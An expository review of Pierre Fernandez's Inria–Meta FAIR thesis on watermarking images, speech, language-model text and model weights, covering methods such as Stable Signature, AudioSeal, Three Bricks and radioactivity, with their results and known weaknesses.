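# The Inria–Meta FAIR watermarking collaboration and Pierre Fernandez's thesis

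## The partnership, its people and the first two methods, 2021–2022

Digital watermarking hides a signal in an image, recording, text or computer model so that people do not notice it but a matching program can detect it. Film studios use it to trace a leaked copy to whoever received it, and news agencies use it to mark their photographs. Research grew in the 1990s, slowed in the 2010s and picked up again after 2020, when image generators and large language models created a new need to tell machine-made content from the rest.

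Pierre Fernandez began a doctorate on watermarking in 2021 and defended the thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, in January 2025. The Rennes centre of Inria, France's national institute for computer science research, shared the doctorate with FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, in Paris. The resulting papers cover images, speech, text and model weights.

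### The people and the CIFRE arrangement

Fernandez had three advisors: Teddy Furon at Inria, and Hervé Jégou and Matthijs Douze at FAIR. Furon, the watermarking specialist, had published on hiding watermarks in images by 2008 and on the statistics of detecting them in 2019. He now heads Artishau, a team that, according to Inria (2025), works on the security, traceability and auditing of AI.

Jégou and Douze came from image search. Jégou was first author of the 2010 paper on product quantization, a way of compressing vectors to make very large collections searchable. Douze is first author of the main paper on FAISS, FAIR's open-source search library. FAIR also had its own large pretrained models to build on. Furon and Jégou had written a paper on image descriptors with Giorgos Tolias in 2014, the year before FAIR opened its Paris laboratory, according to ML Anthology's bibliography page *Furon,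 Teddy*.

Jégou left Meta midway through the doctorate. Fernandez's CV lists Jégou as a co-author of the papers on the two early methods described below and of Stable Signature, the 2023 image watermark, but not of any of the later papers on speech and text.

The legal framework was probably a CIFRE, a French scheme created in 1981 in which a company employs a doctoral student whom a public laboratory co-supervises. Under the terms set out by the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche (2017), the ANRT, a national association that runs the scheme for the ministry, pays the company €14,000 a year for three years, and the company signs a contract with the laboratory that fixes how the research will proceed and who owns the results. PSL (2026), a Paris university, reports the same subsidy and adds that the company may also claim the research tax credit.

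Thin but consistent evidence suggests that Fernandez did his doctorate under a CIFRE contract. In his acknowledgements he thanks a colleague at FAIR for "making the CIFRE what it is today". *Career Paths of Former META FAIR Researchers* (2025), a report by the consultancy Asterès that Meta paid for, describes CIFRE contracts as the standard arrangement for doctoral students at FAIR Paris and counts 64 such students since 2015. Neither source gives the terms between Meta and Inria, so it is unclear who owns the resulting methods.

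### How an embedder and an extractor learn together

A watermark has to meet three conflicting demands. It should be imperceptible, carry enough bits, and be robust, meaning that it survives ordinary edits such as cropping and compression. A stronger signal survives more edits but is more noticeable. Security, meaning resistance to deliberate attempts to remove, read or forge the watermark, is a fourth, harder demand.

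Most current watermarks for images and sound come from two neural networks, an embedder and an extractor, that engineers train as a pair. The usual model is HiDDeN, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2018. One training step goes like this:

1. The embedder takes an image x and a message m of k bits, and outputs a faint pattern δ. The program adds the pattern to the image, x_w = x + αδ, where α sets the strength.
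2. The program applies a random edit to x_w, such as a crop, a rotation, a change of brightness or JPEG compression.
3. The extractor takes the edited image and outputs k numbers. A positive number stands for a 1, a negative number for a 0.
4. The program computes two penalties, one for the visible difference between x and x_w and one for the errors in the message, and adjusts both networks to reduce their weighted sum.

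Step 4 is difficult for edits like JPEG compression, because the adjustment relies on derivatives and JPEG's rounding has no useful derivative. The common fix is to feed the extractor the compressed image but compute derivatives as if compression had changed nothing. Fernandez reports that this often works as well as or better than a smooth approximation of JPEG. After training, the extractor's weights act as the secret key.

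An embedder of this kind works on finished content, which is only one of the options. Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Watermarking Methods for AI-Generated Content*, sort methods by the place where the watermark enters:

- Post-hoc watermarking adds the signal after the content exists, so it works on photographs as well as on generated images.
- Generation-time watermarking, which the taxonomy calls "out-of-model", alters the process of generation, for example the way a language model picks its next word, and leaves the model's weights alone.
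- In-model watermarking changes the weights themselves, so that everything the model generates carries the watermark.

The difference matters most when a company publishes its model. Anyone who downloads the image generator Stable Diffusion can turn off its post-hoc watermark by disabling one line of code, and a user who runs a language model can skip a generation-time watermark. A watermark in the weights can't be turned off this way, but the provider has to train or fine-tune the model to put it there.

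### The detection test

Suppose a platform hides a known k-bit message in its images. To check whether an image is watermarked, the platform uses an extractor to read k bits from it. Edits may have flipped some of the bits, so the platform counts how many match the known message, M, and declares the image watermarked if M reaches a threshold τ. The false positive rate is the probability that an unmarked image reaches this threshold.

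On an unmarked image the extractor's output has nothing to do with the message. Each bit then matches by luck with probability 1/2, like a coin toss, and M follows a binomial distribution. Of the 2^k equally likely strings, C(k, i) agree with the message in exactly i places, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i places out of k. Adding up all the cases at or above the threshold gives

FPR(τ) = [C(k, τ) + C(k, τ+1) + … + C(k, k)] / 2^k.

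With k = 48, the message length Fernandez later used for Stable Signature, there are about 281 trillion possible strings. About 87.8 million of them match the message in at least 41 places, so a threshold of 41 gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 10 million. Another 377 million match in exactly 40 places, so lowering the threshold to 40 raises the rate more than fivefold, to about 1.7 in a million. A platform that tolerates at most one false positive per million must therefore require at least 41 matches, which still allows up to seven misread bits.

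The false-alarm rate must be this small because so many images are checked. Among a billion unmarked images, a threshold of 41 would produce about 310 false alarms and a threshold of 40 about 1,650. A rate of one in a thousand, which would look excellent in many laboratory tests, would produce a million false alarms. The same formula gives the p-value of a single image when τ is replaced by the observed number of matches.

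Fernandez found that the coin-toss assumption does not hold for a HiDDeN extractor. The bits it reads from ordinary images are correlated and strongly biased, so the formula gives the wrong rate. The remedy was whitening, a linear transformation fitted on 10,000 ordinary images that centres the extractor's outputs and removes the correlations between them.

### Watermarking in a self-supervised latent space

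The doctorate's first two methods are meant for content moderation. A platform slightly alters each picture it receives so that it can recognise copies after users have cropped, compressed or captioned them.

The earlier method, which Fernandez, Sablayrolles and colleagues presented in *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces* at the ICASSP conference in 2022, uses an existing network that turns an image into a list of 2,048 numbers, called features. It needs no embedder and no training specific to watermarking. The network comes from DINO, a self-supervised training method, which means it uses no human labels. In DINO, a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network when the two receive different crops and recolourings of the same image. The resulting features change little when the image is edited, as a watermark requires.

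To embed the watermark, the program adjusts the image's pixels while keeping the network fixed. In each of 100 iterations, it applies a random edit, computes the features of the edited image, and shifts the pixels so that those features move towards a secret region. A filter concentrates the changes in textured areas, where people notice them less, and a cap limits the total distortion.

For a watermark that is only present or absent, the secret key is a direction a in feature space. An image with features x counts as watermarked if x lies in a double cone around a, meaning |x·a| > ‖x‖ cos θ. For a randomly drawn key, the false positive rate depends only on the angle θ and the number of dimensions, so the platform can choose the rate first and compute the angle from it. Fernandez cites two works, one of them by Furon in 2019, for the proof that this detector is optimal under Gaussian assumptions.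 To hide k bits, the program uses k perpendicular directions, and the sign of the features' projection on each one gives a bit.

With the angle set for a computed rate of one false positive per million images, the detector flagged one of the 1,281,167 images in the ImageNet collection, close to the 1.3 expected.

The new method was much more robust than its predecessor, by Vukotić and colleagues (2020), which used networks trained to classify images. On 118 professional photographs, at a false positive rate of one in a thousand, it detected every watermark after a 25-degree rotation and 98% after a crop that kept a tenth of the picture. Fernandez's reimplementation of the older method detected 27% and 2%. On more varied photographs from Flickr, the new method's detection rate after the same crop fell to 39%, compared with 6% when a classification network was used instead. That comparison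 is fairly clean because both networks were trained on cropped images. The gap for blur, 99% against 4%, is less informative because only the DINO network was trained on blurred images.

After edits, a hidden message was harder to recover than the watermark was to detect. With 30 bits per image, bit accuracy was 99.9% without edits and 96.7% after rotation, but 79% after heavy JPEG compression, and at that accuracy almost no message was recovered in full. On images of 128 by 128 pixels, cropped to a tenth, bit accuracy fell to 55%, close to guessing, while HiDDeN recovered practically every bit. The method also takes more computation, with a hundred rounds of optimization per image where a trained embedder needs one pass through a network. It also relies on a network that anyone can download, which Kinakh and colleagues showed in 2024 helps attackers.

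### Active image indexing

Platforms could already detect copied images without using watermarks. A copy-detection system turns every known image into a vector, stores the vectors in an index, and looks up the nearest one when a new image arrives. Comparing the new vector with all the others is too slow at scale, so the system divides the space into cells, searches only the cell in which the new vector falls, and stores a coarse approximation of each vector by product quantization. In Fernandez's tests on a million images, this cut the search time from 252 milliseconds to 0.38 and the storage per image from 2,048 bytes to 8. It also made the search less accurate, because an edit can push a copy's vector across the border of a cell, and the search then misses the original, however similar the two images are.

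Active indexing applies the pixel-adjusting trick to this problem. Fernandez dates the method to October 2022 and presented it with the same three advisors at the ICLR conference in 2023. Before the platform releases an image, the program imperceptibly changes the image's pixels to move its vector towards the approximation stored in the index, and so away from the border. Ten steps are enough and take about 40 milliseconds per image. The stored entry stays the same, so treated and untreated images can share an index, and a platform can treat old images at any time.

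In the chapter's tests, the top search result was the right original 75% of the time on average over a range of edits, up from 45%. The chapter's abstract gives the improvement as 40%, which matches neither the 30-point gain nor the relative gain of two thirds. Fernandez also compared the index with two watermarks, each carrying a 20-bit identifier, enough to number a million images.

| Edit before the search | Ordinary index | Active index | Self-supervised watermark | HiDDeN |
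| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| JPEG compression | 72% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Blur | 48% | 96% | 13% | 81% |
| Crop | 14% | 29% | 11% | 92% |
| Average over all edits | 45% | 75% | 42% | 48% |

The comparison put the watermarks at a disadvantage. A single wrong bit counted as a failure, with no error correction, and the self-supervised watermark ran for only 10 steps, without the random edits that make it robust. Even so, HiDDeN was far better on crops.

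A more serious reservation is that Fernandez deliberately chose a crude index to make the effect of active indexing visible. Searching 16 cells instead of one brought untreated images to about the same accuracy as active indexing, and raised the search time only from 0.38 to 0.42 milliseconds. With an index that approximates less, active indexing raised accuracy under random combinations of edits only from 61% to 63%. It therefore looks most useful where memory and search time are very limited. It is also tied to one particular network and index, so a platform that replaces either would have to treat its images again.

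Both methods also require control over an image before it circulates. Social platforms have that control over uploads, and companies that run generative models have it over their models' output. Fernandez arranged the thesis by use. The part on content moderation covers the two methods above. The part on tracing AI-generated content contains Stable Signature for images, AudioSeal for speech and a chapter on text from language models. The last part, on monitoring AI models, covers detecting whether someone has trained a model on watermarked text and marking a model's weights so that its owner can trace a leaked copy.

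## Watermarks for generated images and speech, 2023–2024

If an image generator adds its watermark after making the image, anyone who downloads the generator can switch the watermark off. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) therefore put the watermark into the generator's weights. Jégou, Douze and Furon were co-authors, and the group presented the method at the ICCV computer vision conference.

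### How Stable Signature works

Stable Signature applies to latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion. In these models, a large network refines random noise step by step into a latent, which is a compact grid of numbers that describes an image. A smaller network, the decoder, then turns the latent into pixels. Stable Signature changes only the decoder, because every image passes through it. Developers can adapt the large network without removing the watermark, as long as they keep the modified decoder.

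The researchers first run standard HiDDeN training with 48-bit messages, which takes about a day on eight GPUs. They leave out the usual penalty for visible changes because they discard the embedder after training and keep only the extractor.

Next they choose one fixed message m and fine-tune a copy of the decoder:

1. The generator's own encoder turns an ordinary training image into a latent.
2. The original decoder and the copy each turn this latent back into an image.
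3. The extractor reads 48 numbers m′ from the copy's image.
4. The program adjusts the copy to reduce the loss L = L_m + λL_i.

The message loss is L_m = −Σ [m_i log σ(m′_i) + (1 − m_i) log(1 − σ(m′_i))], where σ converts each m′_i into a probability that the bit is a 1. This loss is largest when the extractor assigns high probability to the wrong bit values. The image loss L_i estimates how different the two decoded images would look to a person, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. The paper's text gives λ as 2.0, but the thesis gives 0.2. The thesis is probably right, because the tests of different weights go no higher than 0.8 and the reported image quality matches the test result at 0.2.

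Fine-tuning runs for 100 iterations with four images each, which takes about a minute on one GPU. Earlier methods of this kind worked only on GANs, an older type of generator, and had to include the watermark from the start of training.

The fine-tuning includes no cropping or compression. The watermark survives such edits because the extractor was trained beforehand to read messages from edited images, and the decoder learns to produce a signal that this extractor can read. In a smaller experiment with 16-bit messages, an extractor trained with edits read 90% of the bits correctly after JPEG compression, while one trained without them read 50%, no better than guessing.

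### Identifying a user's copy

Each copy of the decoder takes a minute to make, so a provider can give every user one with a different message. To trace an image, the provider reads the message in it, compares it with every user's message and picks the user with the closest match, as long as enough bits match.

Each comparison gives an unmarked image another chance to match by luck. If one comparison at threshold τ has a false positive rate of FPR(τ), the rate for all N together is

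FPR(τ, N) = 1 − (1 − FPR(τ))^N ≈ N × FPR(τ).

To keep the overall false-positive rate at one in a million, the provider must raise the threshold from 41 matching bits for one user to 44 for a thousand. By the same formula, the threshold for 100,000 users is 46, which allows only two misread bits.

Fernandez and colleagues made 1,000 watermarked copies of the image generator and generated 100 images with each. They simulated larger groups of users by adding messages that no copy carried. Among 100,000 users, they traced 98% of unedited images to the right copy, but only 40% of images that had been cropped to half their area, brightened and JPEG-compressed. They argue that this could still deter misuse, since someone who makes three such images would be identified about 80% of the time. They traced no image to the wrong user, because the high threshold that prevents false positives also leaves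 badly damaged messages unmatched.

### Detection and image quality

The detection tests used a generator with 2.2 billion parameters, trained on 330 million licensed images, and a decoder that open-source generators also use. For each of ten messages, the researchers generated 1,000 images. They detected more than 90% of the images after a crop that kept 10% of the picture, at a false positive rate below one in a million. At a rate of one in a billion, they detected 99% of unedited images, 84% after the same crop and 65% after the combined edit.

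These false positive rates come from the binomial formula. The formula closely matched the results of a test on 1.4 million ordinary photographs, each compared with ten messages, though it slightly overstated rates below one in a million. The test was too small to check a rate of one in a billion.

The next table gives bit accuracy for Stable Signature and three post-hoc methods, all with 48-bit messages. DCT-DWT is the watermark from Stable Diffusion's original release.

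| Method | Added time per image | No edit | Crop to 10% | Brightness doubled | Combined edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DCT-DWT | 0.14 s | 86% | 52% | 51% | 51% |
| Self-supervised watermark | 0.45 s | 100% | 73% | 93% | 66% |
| HiDDeN | 0.11 s | 99% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Stable Signature | none | 99% | 95% | 97% | 92% |

Stable Signature was far more robust than the watermark it was meant to replace, but slightly less robust than plain HiDDeN. The researchers used HiDDeN without whitening, so the formula doesn't give a reliable false positive rate for it. Stable Signature's advantage is therefore more in where the watermark is placed and the lack of any extra step than in robustness.

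The watermark can't be read from a crop that shows only blue sky, because the decoder learned to put the signal in textured areas. When a user regenerated only part of an existing photograph, bit accuracy was 89% before any further edit and 76% after a crop.

The effect on quality depends on the measure. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the pixels of two images differ less, averaged 30 decibels between the original decoder's image and the watermarked one. The researchers concede that this is a bit low for a watermark, and DCT-DWT reached 39.5. But a user sees only the watermarked version, so it only has to look natural. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with real photographs, changed by only 0.3, to 19.6.

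### Deliberate removal

Anyone who downloads the model also has the weights that carry the watermark, and can try to remove it from them. A watermark's ability to survive cropping is little evidence that it would survive such an attempt. In his thesis, Fernandez tested several attacks, some on finished images and some on the model.

Attackers with no inside knowledge had to damage an image visibly, to below 26 decibels, to make the message unreadable, while those who knew the relevant parts of the generator erased it with little loss of quality, at more than 29 decibels. A leaked extractor also made removal easier, and would let someone frame another user by putting that user's message into an ordinary photograph. The provider therefore has to keep the extractor secret, so outsiders can't check images themselves.

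Attacks on the model were less successful in Fernandez's tests. Reducing the precision of the decoder's weights or retraining it to remove the watermark damaged the images before it damaged the watermark. But he adds in a footnote that Hu and colleagues showed in 2024 that a more sophisticated version of the retraining attack removes the watermark with little harm to the images.

Users can also combine their copies of the model. When two users do this, the bits on which their messages agree survive and the others become random. Two random 48-bit messages agree on about 24 bits, so the combined model's output would match each user's message on about 36 bits on average, well below the 44 that a provider with a thousand users requires. Codes designed for tracing colluders could help, but Fernandez left them for later work. *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model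 Distribution Scenarios*, a 2025 paper from outside the collaboration, also treats distribution to many users as a security problem that existing watermarks have not solved.

To remove Stable Signature, a user has to alter a neural network rather than delete a line of code. That should stop casual users but not skilled ones, and once someone publishes a copy of the model that no longer adds the watermark, others can use it without that skill.

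### DistSeal

After the thesis, Fernandez and other researchers at FAIR returned to the idea without Furon. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ICML machine learning conference, describes DistSeal.

In Stable Signature, the decoder learns only from the extractor's output because the embedder has been discarded. DistSeal keeps an embedder as a teacher. This embedder adds a 64-bit message to the latent z before decoding, producing a watermarked latent z_w. The researchers then train a copy of the decoder to turn the unwatermarked z into the image that the original decoder produces from z_w. They also use the extractor's output to guide the training.

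Rebuffi and colleagues used DistSeal and Stable Signature to put the same watermark into the same decoder. With each method at its best setting, bit accuracy after a combination of JPEG compression, cropping and darkening was 91% for DistSeal and 78% for Stable Signature. Averages over all types of edit were closer, at 97% and 95%. The test compared only the training methods, so it doesn't show how DistSeal compares with the original 2023 system. The generator used in the test makes pictures of ImageNet categories and doesn't follow text prompts.

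DistSeal can also put the watermark into the network that produces the latents, by training it further on watermarked latents. In the diffusion model, this gave an average bit accuracy of 95%, with an FID of 10.9 against 10.7 for the unmarked model. The method also works for autoregressive generators, which build an image from a sequence of discrete tokens, but with a lower bit accuracy of 89%.

Moving the watermark to the latent-producing network protects it if a user replaces the decoder, but makes it vulnerable to fine-tuning. Replacing the decoder defeats Stable Signature whenever a compatible unmarked decoder is available. When the researchers adapted the diffusion model to 50 unmarked images, as a user might for private purposes, bit accuracy fell to 70% at the more aggressive setting. That is about 45 of 64 bits, which roughly one unmarked image in 1,300 would match by chance. The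 provider could therefore no longer detect a typical image at a false positive rate of one in a million. Rebuffi and colleagues recommend marking the latent-producing network if an unmarked decoder is already public, and the decoder if fine-tuning is the greater worry.

### AudioSeal: locating a cloned passage

Marking the weights means altering and re-evaluating every model, and for speech the collaboration instead chose a post-hoc watermark, AudioSeal. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) presented it at ICML. San Roman, like Fernandez, was affiliated with both FAIR and Inria, and Furon was a co-author.

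A forger can reverse the meaning of a genuine speech recording by replacing one word, and a detector that classifies only the file as a whole is of little use against such edits. The best earlier method, WavMark, hides 32 bits in each second of audio. Its detector has to search for the start of each message by trying a new position every twentieth of a second, which is slow, and it can't resolve passages shorter than a second.

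AudioSeal consists of a generator and a detector, trained together. The generator takes a recording s and outputs a faint signal δ of the same length. The watermarked recording is s + δ. The detector gives each of the 16,000 samples in a second of audio a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of the watermark.

The detector learns to find boundaries because the training program cuts holes in the watermark. In each one-second clip it picks five stretches of a tenth of a second. It restores the original sound in a stretch with probability 0.4, inserts silence or a piece of another recording with probability 0.2 each, and otherwise leaves the stretch alone. It then applies an edit such as noise, filtering or a change of speed. The detection loss is the average error over all T samples,

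L_loc = (1/T) Σ BCE(D(s′)_t, y_t),

where s′ is the altered clip, D(s′)_t is the detector's score at sample t, and y_t is 1 where the watermark is present and 0 elsewhere. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the same penalty that Stable Signature uses for each bit.

To keep the watermark inaudible, the researchers relied on auditory masking, in which a louder sound hides a fainter one at the same frequencies and the same moment. The program divides the speech and the watermark into frequency bands and short time windows, then subtracts the loudness of the speech from that of the watermark in each. It penalises the watermark most heavily where this difference is largest, so the watermark gets louder and quieter with the voice.

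AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message that identifies the version of the speech model. The detector decodes the message through separate outputs, so detection doesn't depend on decoding it correctly.

### AudioSeal's results

To test localisation, San Roman and colleagues watermarked one part of a ten-second clip and compared the part that the detector flagged with the true one. They measured intersection over union, which is the overlap of the two parts divided by their combined extent, so a perfect score is 1. When the watermark lasted one second, they report 0.99 for AudioSeal and 0.35 for WavMark. A table in the thesis gives AudioSeal 0.80, still more than twice WavMark's score, for what Fernandez describes as the same test. He doesn't explain the difference.

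The researchers tested robustness on 10,000 watermarked and 10,000 unmarked ten-second clips, using 14 kinds of edit, most of them harsher than in training. Average detection accuracy was 96% for AudioSeal and 85% for WavMark. WavMark did no better than chance when the researchers sped up the clips by a quarter or removed the high frequencies. AudioSeal failed seriously only when they removed everything below 1,500 hertz, where most of the energy of speech lies. Its accuracy dropped to 61%, and it wrongly flagged 60% of unmarked clips. The researchers picked the best threshold separately for each edit, which makes both systems look better than they would in practice, since a platform doesn't know how a file has been edited.

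They also compared AudioSeal with a classifier trained to recognise the output of Voicebox, Meta's speech generator, without a watermark. The classifier perfectly separated Voicebox clips from ordinary recordings, but did much worse when the genuine recordings had passed through a vocoder, the component that turns a description of sound into a waveform. In the hardest case its accuracy was 70%, while AudioSeal still made no errors. The classifier had apparently learned to detect traces of the vocoder rather than fake speech.

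AudioSeal's largest gain is in speed. On one GPU, with clips of one to ten seconds, its detector took about 3.3 milliseconds per clip whether or not a watermark was present. WavMark took 106 milliseconds on watermarked clips and 1,711 on unmarked ones. Speed on unmarked clips matters more on a social platform, where most recordings carry no watermark. AudioSeal took 7 milliseconds to add a watermark, compared with 105 for WavMark.

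In a listening test, participants rated AudioSeal's clips 77 out of 100, WavMark's 72 and untouched speech 80. The margins of error for the two watermarks were six to seven points, so the test doesn't establish that AudioSeal sounds better.

AudioSeal's weak point was attribution, or identifying which model version generated a clip. In a test on edited clips with 10,000 possible versions, it detected and correctly attributed 56% of the clips, compared with 54% for WavMark. But it attributed 12% of the clips it detected to the wrong version, three times WavMark's rate. Its 16-bit message has only 65,536 possible values, so when 10,000 are in use, misreading one or two bits can easily turn one valid message into another. AudioSeal also picks the nearest message however poor the match, whereas Stable Signature doesn't attribute an image if the match is doubtful.

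The more attackers knew about the system, the better they could remove the watermark. Attackers with access to the detector raised the detection error by around 80% while keeping the sound quality high. Those who trained a substitute detector had to degrade the audio badly to raise the error by 50%. San Roman and colleagues conclude that a company can safely publish the training code but must keep the detector's weights confidential. They didn't test forgery, in which someone adds the watermark to genuine speech to discredit it.

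Unlike Stable Signature, AudioSeal also has no formula for converting its score into a p-value. The score comes from a neural network, so the false positive rate has to be estimated by counting errors on unmarked recordings. If ten thousand clips produce no errors, the true rate could still be one in a hundred thousand or one in a billion. Fernandez therefore describes AudioSeal as a filter for flagging suspicious recordings, not as proof that a recording is fake or genuine.

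## Watermarks for generated text and for tracing what models were trained on, 2023–2026

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program uses these probabilities to draw the next token. The text watermarks in Fernandez's thesis steer this draw with random numbers derived from a secret key. A detector with the key can recompute the numbers and compare them with the text, so its score converts directly into a p-value, unlike AudioSeal's.

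### Green lists and Gumbel-max sampling

The group built on two existing schemes. In both, a hash function combines a secret key with the last few tokens, known as the window, and the result seeds a random number generator. Anyone with the key can check a text for the watermark without running the language model.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the green-list scheme in 2023. At each step, the random numbers select a share γ of the vocabulary, often a quarter, as "green". The program adds a bonus δ to the raw score of every green token before it converts the scores into probabilities, so green tokens become more frequent. To test a text of T tokens, the detector counts the green ones. Someone who writes without the key picks a green token with probability γ each time, so the count S on unmarked text follows a binomial distribution, as in the group's test for images. The p-value is

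p = Σ C(T, i) γ^i (1 − γ)^(T − i), summed from i = S to i = T.

The other scheme, Gumbel-max sampling, leaves the model's probabilities alone and replaces only the random draw. Every token v gets a secret number r_v between 0 and 1, and the program picks the token with the largest r_v^(1/p_v), where p_v is the model's probability for that token. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and secret numbers 0.5 and 0.9. The likelier token scores 0.5^1.25 = 0.42 and the other scores 0.9^5 = 0.59, so the program picks the less likely token. Averaged over all possible secret numbers, the program picks each token v with probability exactly p_v, which is why researchers call the scheme distortion-free.

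The winning tokens tend to have secret numbers close to 1, and the detector looks for this tendency with the score

S = −Σ ln(1 − r_t),

where r_t is the secret number of the token at position t. On unmarked text each token adds 1 on average, and S follows a gamma distribution with shape T and scale 1. The token with the secret number 0.9 adds 2.3. On watermarked text the expected score is at least T + 0.64 H, where H is the entropy of the text, a measure of how undecided the model was between tokens. When the model is almost certain of the next token, the secret numbers can't change the choice and leave no trace, so code and exact answers are hard to watermark.

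The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed Gumbel-max watermarking at OpenAI in 2022 but never published a paper about it, as he recalls in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*. The proofs of its main properties appeared in a paper from Rennes.

### Three Bricks: a reliable test

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) addresses the detection and evaluation of these two existing schemes. The co-authors included researchers at the watermarking company Imatag and only one of Fernandez's advisors, Furon. They presented the paper at the WIFS workshop on information forensics.

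Earlier detectors approximated the score's distribution with a normal curve, which is inaccurate in the far tail, where small p-values lie. For example, if a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a 16-token text would contain 4 green tokens on average by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.73. A text with 12 green tokens is 4.6 standard deviations above that average. The normal approximation gives it a p-value of about 2 in a million. The exact binomial sum is 163,669 / 4^16, or about 4 in 100,000, which is twenty times as large. A platform that tolerates one false positive in 100,000 would flag the text under the approximation but not under the exact test.

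Researchers had previously checked false positive rates on only about 500 unmarked texts, too few to measure a rate of one in a thousand. Fernandez and colleagues tested 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens with ten keys each, which gave a million results per setting. With the normal approximation, false positives were far more common than the theoretical rate. The exact formulas brought the two rates closer, but some discrepancy remained.

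The remaining error came from repetition. The same window always produces the same secret numbers, so if a phrase occurs ten times, the test counts the same chance result ten times. An ordinary encyclopaedia entry on a genus of insects, full of repeated line breaks, received a p-value of 10⁻²¹. The researchers fixed this by scoring each combination of window and token only the first time it occurs. After that, the observed and computed rates matched, except for a slight discrepancy in watermarks that use no window.

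A longer window also makes the watermark less robust, because changing one token spoils the score of every later token whose window contains it. If someone replaces 30% of the tokens, about half of the combinations of token and window stay intact with a window of one token, and about a sixth with a window of four. The researchers tested a fairly strong green-list watermark at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. They detected just over three quarters of unedited texts with either window length, but after the replacements they detected 30% with the short window and 3% with the long one.

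### Three Bricks: usefulness and messages

Fernandez and colleagues measured how watermarking affected quality by giving LLaMA models of three sizes six tests of question answering, mathematics and programming. Earlier researchers had mostly measured how far the watermarked text departed from the model's usual output. The Gumbel-max watermark left the average score almost unchanged. The green-list watermark lowered it from 20.5 to 19.1 for the smallest model and from 32.6 to about 32.2 for the largest.

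The result for green lists is weaker than it looks because the researchers used a bonus of δ = 1. In their own detection test on a related chatbot, they detected at most 2% of watermarked texts with a bonus of that size. They therefore measured how much a watermark of little practical use degrades the model's output. They also warned that watermarking might introduce factual errors that the usual quality measures miss.

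Xue (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, found such errors with six watermarking methods, including green lists and Gumbel-max. The experiment gave models documents containing the answer and compared watermarked and ordinary responses to the same questions. Xue attributes the errors partly to altered word choices and partly to their later effects, since an odd word early in an answer can draw the model's attention away from the document. The errors are more surprising with Gumbel-max, which on average shouldn't pick a wrong word more often than ordinary sampling. Correcting both word choice and attention removed about 90% of the errors at the same detection rate.

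The last part of *Three Bricks* extends detection to messages, such as a user's identifier. Each user needs a different set of secret numbers, and generating 10,000 sets to test one text would be slow. The researchers instead use one long list for all users, with user m's set starting at position m. For each token, the detector shifts the list by the token's number in the vocabulary and adds it to a running total. Entry m of the final total is user m's score, so one pass through the text scores every user. After correcting the p-values for the number of users, as in Stable Signature, the detector identifies the user with the lowest one.

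The researchers simulated 1,000 users who each generated 100 texts, averaging 149 tokens, then enlarged the pool of users by adding identifiers that no text carried. Among 10,000 users, with an overall false positive rate of one in a million, they traced 55% of the texts with green lists and 46% with Gumbel-max. Among 100,000 users, they reported tracing about half, with no text attributed to the wrong user. These texts were unedited, and the results for replaced tokens suggest that paraphrasing would sharply reduce the percentages.

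### Radioactivity

Developers often train new models on the output of existing ones, with or without permission. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (NeurIPS 2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, including Douze and Furon, showed that a text watermark can reveal such training. The term "radioactive" comes from a 2020 paper by Sablayrolles, Douze, Schmid and Jégou, who altered images to leave a trace in any classifier trained on them.

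The researchers used the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat to write 100,000 instructions with answers, totaling about 14 million tokens. They did this once with a green-list watermark and once without, then mixed the two sets in proportions ranging from 0% to 100% watermarked text. They fine-tuned an older model, Llama-1, on each mixture and looked for traces of the watermark in the fine-tuned models.

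Running the ordinary detector on the new model's output doesn't work well. Green lists for different windows are unrelated, so the new model can only have learned a preference for green tokens after windows that occurred in its watermarked training text. The tester has to find those windows. With access to the model's weights, the tester feeds the model watermarked text, which recreates the relevant windows, and records the token it predicts at each position. This is called "reading mode". If the model is available only as an online service, the tester prompts it with similar questions and scores only the tokens in its answers that follow windows common in the watermarked text.

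The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the original model's owner kept the exact text used in the training, which it might have done if the suspect used an identifiable account.

| Access to the suspect model | Owner kept the training text | Owner has only similar text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% watermarked | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% watermarked |
| Output only | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% watermarked | p below 10⁻⁵ with about 10% watermarked |

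Membership inference, the usual way of testing whether a model has seen a particular text, worked only in the top left case.

Repetition causes more trouble here than in ordinary detection, because the tester scores hundreds of thousands of tokens and the prompts themselves carry the watermark. A model that never trained on watermarked text can copy a green token from earlier in the prompt and produce a false positive. Sander and colleagues therefore also skipped every token whose window had already appeared in the text before it. They checked this on models that had not trained on watermarked text, for which p-values should average 0.5. With the extra rule, the averages were 0.46 for open models and 0.42 for closed ones. With only the rule from *Three Bricks*, the average for closed models was below 10⁻³⁰.

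Reaching p below 0.00001 with 5% watermarked text, about 700,000 tokens, required the suspect model's weights, the owner's key and fresh watermarked text similar to the training data. The result comes from one experiment that used a strong watermark, a window of two tokens and three passes over a small fine-tuning set. The researchers did not train a model from scratch on trillions of tokens, where each window might leave a much fainter trace.

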